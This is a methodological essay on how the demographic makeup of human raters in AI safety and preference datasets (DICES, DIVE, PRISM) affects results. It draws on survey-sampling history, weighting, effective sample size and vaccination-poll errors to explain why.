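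The researchers crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups to make 30 cells, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Everyone lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed to see harmful content. The balanced cells therefore all lacked people with less schooling and people who avoid disturbing images. Some ethnic labels were also broad. "East Asian" included Middle Eastern raters, and "South Asian" included Southeast Asians.

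Each person scored about 50 images from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it. Five more images were harmless and served as checks, such as a photograph of a dog for a prompt that asked for one. The team excluded 20 people who had completed too few tasks. Software flagged others who failed the checks, finished in under 20 minutes, wrote hardly any comments, contradicted themselves or chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. Because "not harmful" was the most common answer, the last criterion could flag sincere raters. A reviewer read the flagged submissions before deciding which to discard.

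| | DICES-350 | DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 conversations | 1,000 images with prompts |
| Raters after exclusions | 104 | 637 |
| Items per rater | 350 | about 50 |
| Ratings per item | 104 | about 32 |
| Total ratings | 36,400 | 31,980 |
| Planned cells | 12 | 30 |
| Ratings per item from each ethnic group | 13 to 25 | about 6 |

The two teams used similar numbers of ratings for different purposes. DICES-350 has enough raters per conversation for a rough comparison of groups on a single case. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot promises to be there when the user returns. Sixteen of 23 Black raters (70 per cent) called this unsafe, against 9 of 25 White raters (36 per cent). Even with this many raters, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. DIVE has too few ratings per image for such a comparison,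 but its averages over many images draw on six times as many people as DICES-350.

### Why the analysis looks at combinations of traits

Comparing one trait at a time can completely hide a disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of young women and older men call a response unsafe, but only 40 per cent of older women and young men do. If the four groups are equal in size, the average is 50 per cent for women, men, young people and older people. An analyst who compared genders and then ages would find no difference, even though some of these groups differ by 20 points.

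Looking at every combination creates a shortage of raters, since 104 people spread over 12 cells leave about nine in each. A multilevel model helps by estimating several sources of variation together. In simplified form, Homan and colleagues model how unsafe rater i finds conversation j as

score(i, j) = demographic effects(i) + u(i) + v(j) + noise

Here u(i) is the rater's personal strictness and v(j) is how alarming raters in general find the conversation. As the score rises past two thresholds, the rating changes from "safe" to "unsure" and then to "unsafe". Including u(i) keeps the model from counting one strict person's 350 answers as 350 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group.

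The model also assumes that the values of u cluster around zero in a bell curve, and so do the values of v. This assumption lets it borrow strength: it pulls an extreme estimate based on little data towards the average. An analyst can treat demographic cells in the same way:

cell estimate = w × cell's own average + (1 − w) × overall average, with w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of raters in the cell, and k is the variance between raters within a cell divided by the variance between the cells' true averages. Suppose k is 6 and the whole pool calls 40 per cent of responses unsafe. A cell of 4 raters with an average of 70 per cent gets a weight of 0.4 and an estimate of 52 per cent. With 24 raters and the same average, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 64 per cent. A fuller model would replace the overall average with a prediction from the cell's traits, so that the estimate for young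 Latino raters also used data from other young raters and from older Latinos. The Bayesian version gives each unknown quantity a starting distribution, updates it with the data and reports a credible interval, which has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

Homan and colleagues applied this pooling to individual raters and conversations but not to demographic cells. Each trait and combination of traits had its own coefficient, constrained only by a weak starting assumption. The estimates for small cells therefore drew little on data from other cells, and many of the estimates are very uncertain.

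### Where the groups differed

The combined DICES analysis covers 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 overall verdicts. The table gives results from the version without combinations of traits. A ratio above 1 means the first group leaned more towards "unsafe". Homan and colleagues call these figures odds ratios, but they describe a probit model, for which that label is only approximate. The direction and interval therefore matter more than the exact size.

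| Comparison | Ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White raters | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous and White raters | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Latino and White raters | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
| Black and White raters | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian and White raters | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Women and men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| Trend from younger to older | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

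Younger raters chose "unsafe" more often, although a few sentences in the paper state the reverse, contradicting its tables and discussion. The intervals for gender and for the Black and Latino comparisons include 1, so on average those groups may not have differed from the groups they were compared with.

Gender had almost no estimated effect overall, but the results differed by ethnicity. When the researchers let the effect of gender vary by ethnicity, the estimated ratio for women relative to men was about 1.3 among White raters, 0.6 among East Asians and 2 among South Asians. The East Asian ratio was clearly lower than the White ratio, at 0.47 times its value (interval 0.23 to 0.93). The evidence that the South Asian ratio differed from the White ratio was weaker. It was 1.56 times as high, but the interval of 0.87 to 2.83 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

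Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity matters only in combination with other traits. Their simpler model contradicts this because it gives a threefold ratio for South Asian raters. The ratio falls to 1.27 in the model that includes combinations of traits, but there it applies only to the reference group, men with degrees in the first phase of data collection. Neither model includes country, so some of the South Asian effect may come from living in India.

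They also highlight Indigenous raters without a college education, for whom the extra ratio was 3.12. The dataset has only ten Indigenous raters, and the interval of 0.79 to 15.71 is compatible with no effect. Education made no clear difference in the other groups.

Rastogi and colleagues used simpler rank tests on DIVE to estimate the chance that a rater from one group would give a higher harm score than a rater from another, where 50 per cent means no difference. For personal harm, the chance was 55 per cent for women over men and 57 per cent for Black over White raters. For Gen Z over Gen X it was 50.3 per cent, a difference that was statistically significant but negligible in practice. The tests adjusted for topic and other traits, but apparently not for each person supplying about 50 scores, so all these results are probably less certain than the tests indicate.

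The gaps narrowed to 52 per cent for gender and 53 per cent for Black and White raters when the question was about harm to other people. A developer who asks raters to predict other people's reactions will therefore tend to see less disagreement than one who asks for the raters' own reactions.

Combinations of traits mattered in DIVE too. The team divided the agreement within each group by its members' agreement with outsiders. Gen Z raters as a whole scored 1.04, meaning they agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders, while Black Gen Z raters scored 1.39 and Black millennials 1.30. Black raters of Gen X or older scored only 1.06. Of the 41 groupings tested, only Black raters overall, Black Gen Z raters and Black millennials had statistically significant results after a correction for multiple comparisons. No combination of age and gender was significant even without the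 correction.

To see how this could affect an ordinary safety test, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings per image from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, Black, Latino and South Asian raters each typically flagged 24 to 28, or about 6 per cent, that the remaining raters passed. The contest's policy raters also missed many bias images that DIVE's raters scored as harmful, whereas the DICES experts had been stricter than the crowd. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic data on the policy raters, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

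Group differences in DICES did not match those in DIVE. Age had a clear effect in DICES and almost none in DIVE, while the gap between Black and White raters was the largest ethnic difference in DIVE but uncertain in DICES. The datasets differed in content, questions and countries. A developer would be unwise to plan recruitment for one project around the groups that disagreed in another. Both teams chose provocative or disputed material, so ordinary chatbot answers would probably divide raters less.

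### More raters or more items

Having many people rate each item is expensive. At the more usual five ratings per item, the 36,400 ratings in DICES-350 would have covered 7,280 conversations instead of 350.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. They simulated human answers based on DICES and other datasets, and also simulated two AI models, one that answered as people did and one with added errors. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings with which a statistical test could tell the models apart.

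The best way to divide ratings between conversations and raters depended on the measure. For agreement with the majority vote, the DICES simulation needed 1,000 ratings, one for each of 1,000 conversations. When the measure compared the full spread of answers, 500 ratings were enough, and the best arrangement was 80 raters on each of about six conversations. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise developers to add items if they care about the majority verdict, and to add raters, often to more than ten per item, if they care about the range of opinion.

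These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead resampled real ratings while keeping each rater's answers linked. In a dataset of social media comments where the same people rated batches of 20, this raised the total number of ratings needed for majority-vote accuracy from 500 to 2,500. A developer who ignores repeated raters may think a test is much more reliable than it is.

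Adding more raters per item is not always the best use of a fixed budget. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used collections of emotion labels to predict how a whole panel would judge each item. In all 15 settings tested, predictions were better when the budget was spread over more items than when it was concentrated on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

None of this work measures differences between groups of raters, for which the number of people is the main constraint. If all groups judge the same items, the uncertainty in one group's average comes from two sources:

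variance = (variance between raters ÷ number of raters) + (noise variance ÷ total ratings)

Giving each person more items reduces only the second term. Suppose raters in a group differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 25 raters, the margin of error can't fall below about 8 points however many items they judge, while with 125 raters the minimum is 3.5 points. Homan and colleagues recommend that a team with little money hire more raters and give each one fewer items, which is how DIVE was designed.

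Rastogi and colleagues also tried a cheaper substitute, instructing a small open version of Google's Gemma model to answer as a member of each demographic group. Its scores correlated only weakly with the real raters' scores (about 0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Larger current models might do better, but a developer would still need real raters from each group to check them.

### From group differences to a single verdict

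Balanced recruitment helps developers find where groups disagree, but the pool's raw totals are not a population average. In the "lynching tree" conversation, 61 of the 104 raters (59 per cent) chose "unsafe". If a chatbot's users were 60 per cent White, 12 per cent Black and 28 per cent from other groups, weighting the answers to those shares would lower the figure to about 48 per cent, less than a majority.

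Weighting would not settle whether a majority should decide. A company could block an image whenever any group finds it harmful, follow the judgment of the group the image depicts, or require broad agreement before blocking it. These rules could give different answers for the images that South Asian raters flagged and others passed. With a larger sample, the company could measure the disagreement more precisely, but it would still have to choose a rule and defend it to the people who disagree with the result.

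## Probability samples and weights in survey research

Weighting raters' answers to match a chatbot's users works only if the raters from each group judge much as the rest of that group would, and people who sign up for rating work may not. Survey statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1890s. They prefer to select people at random, so that enthusiasm and convenience don't affect who is chosen, and they use weights to correct what they can of the remaining differences between the sample and the population.

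### Miniature populations and Neyman's objection

The earliest national samples were designed to resemble the whole country. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, describes how Anders Kiær, the first director of Norway's statistics office, chose districts that together resembled the nation in age, marital status and occupation, as recorded in the 1891 census. A survey of about 80,000 adults chosen this way informed a proposal for disability insurance. Kiær later admitted that he had seriously underestimated how many people were disabled, and large Norwegian surveys stopped using his method.

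In the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose about 15 per cent of the returns from the 1921 census to keep before officials destroyed the rest. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts that together matched the national averages for seven characteristics. The averages of other characteristics often did not match, and even for the seven, the spread of values matched poorly. A sample can have the right average age, for instance, and still contain too few children and too few old people.

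Gini and Galvani began to doubt that anyone could define a "generally representative" sample. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, replied that "representative" should describe the method of selection. He called a method representative if it lets researchers state how accurate their results are, whatever the population's unknown features.

Random selection lets a researcher measure the uncertainty in an estimate. If she draws 1,000 people by lottery, the laws of chance determine how often the sample's average will fall within a given distance of the true one. She can therefore calculate a range by a procedure that captures the true average in, say, 95 per cent of samples and misses it in the other 5 per cent. Neyman named this range a confidence interval.

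A hand-matched sample fails the test because its accuracy depends on how the matched characteristics relate to everything else. Checking this would require the kind of extensive inquiry that the sample was meant to replace. Neyman attributed good results from such samples to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck".

He also objected to the size of the Italian districts, some of which had about a million inhabitants, because choosing 29 of them was like gambling £100 on a single bet. For a survey of Polish workers, he recommended a random draw of 1,621 small districts of about 250 people each, spread over 113 regions and types of place. This let him calculate that the errors in the resulting tables would stay below 4.5 per cent, with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong.

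### Weighting by the chance of selection

Neyman's argument does not require everyone to have the same chance of selection. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave an estimator for samples with unequal chances. If yᵢ is the answer of person i, and πᵢ is that person's chance of selection, then

estimated population total = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over everyone in the sample

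Suppose a company has 900 English-speaking and 100 Welsh-speaking customers, and wants enough Welsh speakers to study separately. It samples 90 English speakers, each with a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and 50 Welsh speakers, each with a 1 in 2 chance. In the sample, 45 English speakers and 40 Welsh speakers prefer answer A, so the raw share is 85 out of 140, or 61 per cent. But each sampled English speaker represents ten customers and each sampled Welsh speaker represents two, so the weighted estimate is 450 + 80 = 530 customers out of 1,000, or 53 per cent.

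Weighting works because it makes each person count once on average. An English speaker appears in a tenth of the samples that the company might draw and counts ten times whenever she appears, so she counts once when averaged over all the samples. The same is true of everyone else, so the estimate is right on average whatever the customers think. The method fails for anyone with no chance of selection, since weights can only adjust for people who could appear in the sample. It also fails for volunteers, because nobody knows what chance to divide by. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that statisticians who use volunteers must either estimate those chances or predict the answers of the people who are missing, and both need a model that could be wrong.

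Kalton lists what a survey needs if it is to avoid such assumptions altogether:

- a list that covers the whole population
- a known, non-zero chance of selection for everyone on it
- an answer from everyone selected
- weights that correct for unequal chances

Real surveys fall short of this because sampling lists miss people and response rates have fallen steeply since the 1970s. Pfeffermann (2023) wrote in *Comments on "Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling"*, a reply to Kalton, that even probability samples are practically never representative. A random draw is still valuable when many people refuse, because neither the researcher's preferences nor volunteers' eagerness affects who is invited, and researchers can study refusal and work to reduce it.

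### The polls of 1936 and 1948

The *Literary Digest*'s poll for the 1936 American presidential election shows how even a very large sample can mislead when it isn't drawn at random. The magazine posted ballots to ten million people whose names came from telephone directories, lists of car owners and voter rolls. About two million replied, and 57 per cent of them favoured Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61 per cent of the vote. People with telephones and cars were richer than most voters, and the richer among them may also have been keener to reply. Kalton reports that when two statisticians reweighted the replies in 2017, using how respondents said they had voted in 1932, the poll put Roosevelt ahead but still greatly underestimated his share.

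Pollsters tried to prevent such lopsided samples with quotas. An interviewer had to find, for example, a set number of women under 35 but could choose which ones. In 1948 the leading polls used this method and predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman, who won by more than four points. Quotas were only part of the reason the polls were wrong, because the pollsters had also stopped interviewing too early to catch late changes of mind. Quota sampling treats the people interviewers find in each group as if they were a random sample of that group. Kalton notes that its results often but not always resemble those of probability samples, and a pollster cannot know in advance whether a particular quota sample will do so.

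### Weighting a pool of 100 raters

When a sample has the wrong proportions, researchers can adjust it afterwards by post-stratification. They divide each group's share of the population by its share of the sample and weight everyone in that group by the result.

If a pool of 100 raters has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, but graduates make up half of the population it was drawn from, each graduate gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each non-graduate a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 52 of the graduates (65 per cent) and 9 of the non-graduates (45 per cent) prefer answer A, the raw result is 61 per cent and the weighted result is 55 per cent.

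The correction costs precision, because half of the estimate now depends on 20 people. The American statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 100, and their squares add up to 80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5² = 156.25. The effective sample size is 100²/156.25 = 64, so the weighted pool is about as precise as a random sample of 64 people, and the margin of error grows from 9.8 to about 12.3 percentage points. With only five non-graduates among the 100, the effective size would drop to 19, and with none, weighting could not correct for their absence.

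Developers often need to match several traits at once, but they may know the population's shares of women and of graduates without knowing its share of female graduates. Raking adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the totals fit. Suppose the 80 graduates are 50 men and 30 women, the 20 non-graduates are 10 men and 10 women, and the population is also half men and half women.

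| | Graduate men | Graduate women | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the pool | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| After adjusting for education | 31.3 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| After adjusting for sex | 27.8 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 28.6 |
| After repeating until both fit | 28.2 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 28.2 |

Adjusting for sex slightly upsets the balance by education, but each further cycle upsets it less. The final weights match the population totals for sex and for education, but not necessarily for combinations of the two. If the four combinations were equally common in the population, raking would still give too much weight to graduate men and to women without degrees, because it keeps the association between sex and education found in the pool. This is a drawback for rating work, since DICES and DIVE found some of their disagreements between groups defined by combinations of traits.

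### Three surveys of vaccination in 2021

Pollsters can rarely test their corrections, because they seldom know the true answer. They could during the American vaccination campaign, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept an official count of adults who had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with that count.

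| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 every two weeks | 1,000 a wave |
| People it could invite | Active Facebook users | Households with a phone number or email on file | Members of a panel recruited from a list of postal addresses |
| Weights for education and race | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

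The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the larger surveys had very narrow intervals around estimates that were far too high. Late reporting by the states could have made the official count slightly wrong, but even if that count were off by 5 per cent, the Facebook survey would still be off by 14 to 20 percentage points.

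For the two large surveys, Facebook invited a random sample of its active users each day, and the Census Bureau drew households at random from its address list. But the bureau had a phone number or email address for only about 81 per cent of households and could not reach the rest, and in both surveys the people who answered differed from those who did not. Ipsos, by contrast, recruits its panel by post and lends tablets and internet access to members who have neither. In one wave, only 21 respondents, about 1 per cent of the sample, came from this offline group, and leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

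Part of the Facebook survey's error came from its weights, which adjusted for age and sex but not for education. In late March, people with no more than a high school education made up 39 per cent of American adults but only 21 per cent of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. Judging roughly from the Household Pulse data, correcting the mix of education would have lowered the Facebook estimate by about 3 points, when it was about 11 points too high. Most of the error therefore had other causes. The Household Pulse survey itself was weighted for education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May.

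Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave by age and sex alone, as the Facebook survey did. The Axios–Ipsos error grew by only one point, leaving its estimate 2 points too high, while Facebook's was 11 points too high. On this evidence, recruitment mattered more than the weighting formula.

Surveys elsewhere were also inaccurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024), a study of the Facebook survey's Indian version, found an average error of 37 per cent, against 14 per cent for a designed survey about a tenth of its size. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 surveys with vaccination records and found a median error of 9.8 points. Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official American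 figure.

### How 250,000 answers can be worth ten

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that explains these results. Let N be the population, n the number of people who answer and σ the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. Let ρ be the correlation, again across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. Then

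sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, random or not. The error of a sample average equals the covariance between whether people answer and what their answers would be, divided by f = n/N, the share of people who answer. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula.

The Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week (n) from a population of about 255 million adults (N), so √((N − n)/n) is about 32. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 32 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A random sample has a typical error of σ/√n, so a random sample of (0.5/0.16)², or about 10, people would typically be off by the same amount. Bradley and colleagues calculated from the survey's actual error that its estimate in April 2021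 was as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Kish's formula would not have revealed this. It accounts only for the precision lost through unequal weights, so the effective sample size it gives can be large even when the estimate is biased. The Facebook survey's weights reduced its effective size by about a third, to roughly 170,000.

A correlation of 0.01 between having a trait and answering a survey can reflect a large difference in response rates. Suppose half of all adults have had a vaccine, and 1.29 in every thousand vaccinated people answer the survey, compared with 0.67 in every thousand unvaccinated people. The vaccinated are then almost twice as likely to respond and make up 66 per cent of the sample, but the correlation is only 0.01 because so few people in either group respond. Pooling ten weeks of such answers would leave the estimate at 66 per cent while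 shrinking the reported margin of error from 0.2 points to less than 0.1.

Random selection prevents this because the correlation ρ then differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N, or 0.00006 for American adults. The large N in the formula cancels out, leaving the familiar error of about σ/√n, so a random sample of a thousand people can describe a large country about as well as a small one. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred.

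Low response does less harm when it comes late in the process. Bradley and colleagues point out that about half of the panel members Axios–Ipsos invites respond. If the panel is sound, the relevant N is the roughly 2,000 people invited, and a correlation of 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated would produce an error of only half a percentage point. The correlation could be higher. But when half of the people invited respond, a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a one-point gap between the response rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and a survey team can realistically keep the gap that small with reminders and payment.

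### Biased samples that are still useful

The designers of the Facebook survey disputed that it was only as informative as a random sample of ten people. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but said they had built it to detect changes and local outbreaks quickly. Such a survey can tolerate a bias that stays roughly constant. A random sample of ten could not rank the 50 states by vaccination at all. They estimated that ranking the states as well as their survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

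They also objected that Meng's correlation is calculated as if every answer were true, when some people may wrongly report that they have had a vaccine. A correlation calculated from the total error mixes the effect of false answers with the effect of who responded, so a survey team cannot use it to tell which of the two to fix. Bradley and colleagues accept that the correlation loses its simple meaning in that case, though their estimate of the effective sample size still holds.

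The two sides still disagree about trends. Both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so their bias was not constant. Facebook's state rankings became much more accurate between March and May, once vaccination rates differed more between states. The survey therefore ranked states fairly well but was poor at estimating how many people had been vaccinated, and its designers had published those estimates too.

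Developers use raters to measure both changes and levels. A company that asks the same pool to compare each new version of a model with the last one may learn which is better even if the pool is unrepresentative. This fails if the new version differs in a way that matters more to raters than to users. For example, people whose job is to read answers closely may welcome longer ones that users would skip. A company that wants to know what share of its users would find an answer offensive needs to measure a level, and the Facebook survey was least reliable for levels.

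### What pollsters disclose, and how they treat volunteers

Pollsters' professional standards allow opt-in samples and rely mainly on disclosure. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for pollsters in the United States, requires in its code of ethics that researchers publish whom they set out to study, how they recruited people, how many took part, what they asked and how they weighted the answers. The usual margin of error assumes known chances of selection, so researchers who report a measure of precision for an opt-in sample must describe the model behind it and its assumptions. In 2010 an AAPOR task force advised against using opt-in panels to estimate a population's views. A second task force, in 2013, accepted them for some purposes if researchers could defend their assumptions.

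The Pew Research Center, which runs a randomly recruited panel, has repeatedly tested opt-in samples. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, reproduces Pew's 2016 results on 20 questions with known answers. Pew's own panel was wrong by an average of 7.8 points. One opt-in sample did better, at 5.8, and several others fell between 7.2 and 8.1, so using a probability sample did not ensure a more accurate result. By 2023 Pew was finding a clearer gap, with average errors of 2.6 points for randomly recruited panels and 5.8 for opt-in samples.

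Pew's *For Weighting Online Opt-in Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) examined how well weighting could reduce bias in opt-in samples. The choice of variables mattered more than the statistical method. Adding political traits such as party affiliation to the usual demographics helped, but even the best adjustment removed only about 30 per cent of the bias.

### No list of willing and competent raters

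A developer could not meet the first of Kalton's conditions, because nobody keeps a list of everyone who is willing and able to compare chatbot answers. A vendor's register covers only people who have already signed up, so a random draw from it represents only those people.

A company has a list of its own users and could invite a random sample of accounts to do paid rating. Some people share an account or hold several, and the list would omit people who are affected by the model but never use it. Refusal would probably be the bigger problem. A survey takes a few minutes, but the DICES raters spent about 12 hours each, and some of OpenAI's contractors worked full time. If 2 per cent of those invited agreed, the company would again have a pool of volunteers. It could copy Ipsos by inviting fewer people and spending more on each, with good pay, short tasks, reminders and equipment for those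 who need it.

Competence tests remove still more people. An opinion poll counts the views of someone who reads slowly or occasionally misunderstands a question, while a developer may reject that person as a rater. This is reasonable when raters are checking facts. When the aim is to find out what the public dislikes, screening biases the results if the people who fail would have judged differently from those who pass, just as refusals can bias a survey. A developer could measure this bias by collecting some ratings from people who failed.

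Sampling theory fits the prompts much better than it fits the raters. A company's records of what users ask can serve as a nearly complete list of prompts, there is no nonresponse, and the company can set each prompt's chance of selection. It might sample one in ten medical questions and one in a thousand requests for a poem, then apply Horvitz and Thompson's weights to estimate how often its raters would prefer a new model across all its traffic. The estimate would still reflect only the preferences of the company's own raters.

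### What weights leave out

Weighting has the same limits for raters as for respondents. Eckman and colleagues explain that bias arises when some trait affects both whether people take up labelling work and how they label. They cite research showing that people who do online piecework are younger, better educated and poorer than average, and spend more time at home and alone. A developer could weight for age and education if it asked raters about them, but it would seldom have reliable population figures for time spent alone or attitudes to AI.

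In the pool of 100 above, weighting moved support for answer A from 61 to 55 per cent. That estimate is correct only if the 20 non-graduates resemble non-graduates in general. Suppose 45 per cent of the non-graduates in the pool prefer A, but only 30 per cent of all non-graduates do, because those who look for rating work online are unusually comfortable with long written answers. If the graduates are typical, true support for A is 47.5 per cent. The weighted result would still wrongly show majority support for A, and readers would have more reason to believe it because the weighted pool matched the population by education.

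Rating projects also collect far fewer answers per item than surveys do. Poll respondents usually answer every question, whereas Eckman and colleagues put the normal number of labels per item at about three. Three people cannot represent a population, and if none of them belongs to a given group, weights cannot supply that group's view of the item. Weights can still help across a whole dataset, and Eckman and others have tried this for training data with a method called PAIR. The PRISM project instead recruited some of its raters to match national censuses.

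Disclosure is much easier to transfer because it doesn't require a random sample. Eckman and colleagues ask developers to publish their instructions, pictures of the rating screen and the rules by which they select raters, and raise the possibility of publishing demographics too. A developer following AAPOR's code would also name its target population and say how many people each vendor invited, how many failed the screening test and how it weighted the rest.

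### Forty thousand judgments from forty people

A developer that reports an effective sample size should also allow for the number of judgments that each rater makes. The DICES analysis did so by estimating each rater's personal strictness. A simpler formula shows how much information is lost when the same people judge again and again. If each of k raters makes m comparisons, and two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of r, then

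effective number of judgments = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 40 raters each judge 1,000 comparisons and the correlation between judgments by the same rater is 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. The 40,000 judgments are then equivalent to about 785 independent ones.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 672 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 785 |
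| 40 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 798 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 6,723 |

The effective number cannot exceed 40/0.05 = 800, no matter how many comparisons the 40 raters make. Dividing the same 40,000 comparisons among 400 raters raises the effective number more than eightfold. This is Neyman's point about the Italian districts, with each rater as one very large district. The correlation may be close to zero when raters check arithmetic, and much higher when they judge political or offensive content. At a correlation of 0.2, 40,000 comparisons from 40 raters would be equivalent to only about 200 independent ones.

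A developer that ignored the correlation would report a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points for the 40,000 comparisons, when the correct margin is about 3.5 points. Even the correct margin covers only chance variation, not bias in how the raters were chosen, so it would be the same if all 40 were friends of the researchers. The developer should therefore publish the number of raters, in total and in each group, next to the number of judgments. If 32 of the 40 raters were graduates and the developer weighted them to match a population that was half graduates, the eight raters without degrees would represent half the population, and the effective number of comparisons would fall from 785 to about 500.

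## Raters matched to a census: the PRISM dataset

Most developers could not draw their raters at random, but they could recruit volunteers until the pool's demographics resembled census figures. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried this in Britain and the United States while collecting preference data from around the world. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The 8,011 conversations contain 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a profile of the person who rated it.

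### What the participants did

The participants joined through Prolific, which also supplied DIVE's raters, in November and December 2023. They first completed a survey about their background, their experience with AI and how they wanted a model to behave. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community.

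The participant began each conversation by writing a prompt. Up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The task took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. PRISM's participants received no definition of a good answer, so in Coyne's terms they supplied evidence about their own preferences. They were also more varied. About 59 per cent had degrees, compared with 89 per cent of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey, and 7 per cent were 65 or older, compared with none.

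### Why a sample from 75 countries was still mostly Western

The team ran 33 recruitment studies: one in the United States, one in Britain and 31 elsewhere. Outside those two countries, it tried to allot a similar number of participants to each world region, capped each country at 100 and balanced men and women where it could.

Prolific did not have enough members in most of the world for this to work. PRISM required participants to speak fluent English and live in the country where they were born. About 100,600 Prolific members qualified, and nearly 70 per cent of them lived in the United States or Britain. All 6,584 eligible members in Africa lived in South Africa, and the single study for Asia had only 32 eligible people. Nobody in PRISM reported living in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, which together have nearly half of the world's population. Participants were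 born in 75 countries, 23 of which had one participant each.

The two census-matched samples supplied almost half of the participants, which tilted the dataset further. Overall, 65 per cent of participants were White and 59 per cent were native English speakers.

### What "census-representative" means

For the American and British samples, the team used a Prolific service that sets quotas by age, gender and ethnicity and lets volunteers fill them. The service matches each trait separately to a simplified census, but not combinations of traits, such as the share of older Black women. If places for a group such as the over-65s fill too slowly, Prolific gives those places to other people.

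The team ordered 300 people per country, Prolific's minimum. Cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who returned after Prolific had replaced them, so the samples grew to 386 in the United States and 341 in Britain. The researchers compared the usable participants with recent census data and found too many White and middle-aged people in the American sample.

They corrected some of this by discarding people from over-represented groups, which cut the American sample from 297 to 230 and the British one from 283 to 243. Some groups' shares were still wrong by up to about 7 percentage points. The British sample had too few people over 65, and the American one still had too many White people. With post-stratification weights they could have kept everyone, but weighting could not have filled gaps such as the lack of Asian women aged 45 to 54.

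| | Probability sample | PRISM's American and British samples |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | People on a list meant to cover the population | Prolific members with fluent English and a computer who live where they were born |
| Chance of selection | Known for everyone on the list | Unknown |
| Who fills a place | Someone drawn by lot | A volunteer who fits an open quota |
| Refusals | Researchers can count them and follow up | Researchers cannot tell who saw the task and ignored it |
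| Match to the population | All traits, apart from chance, if everyone responds | Age, gender and ethnicity, approximately |
| Margin of error | Follows from the random draw | Depends on volunteers resembling the rest of their group |

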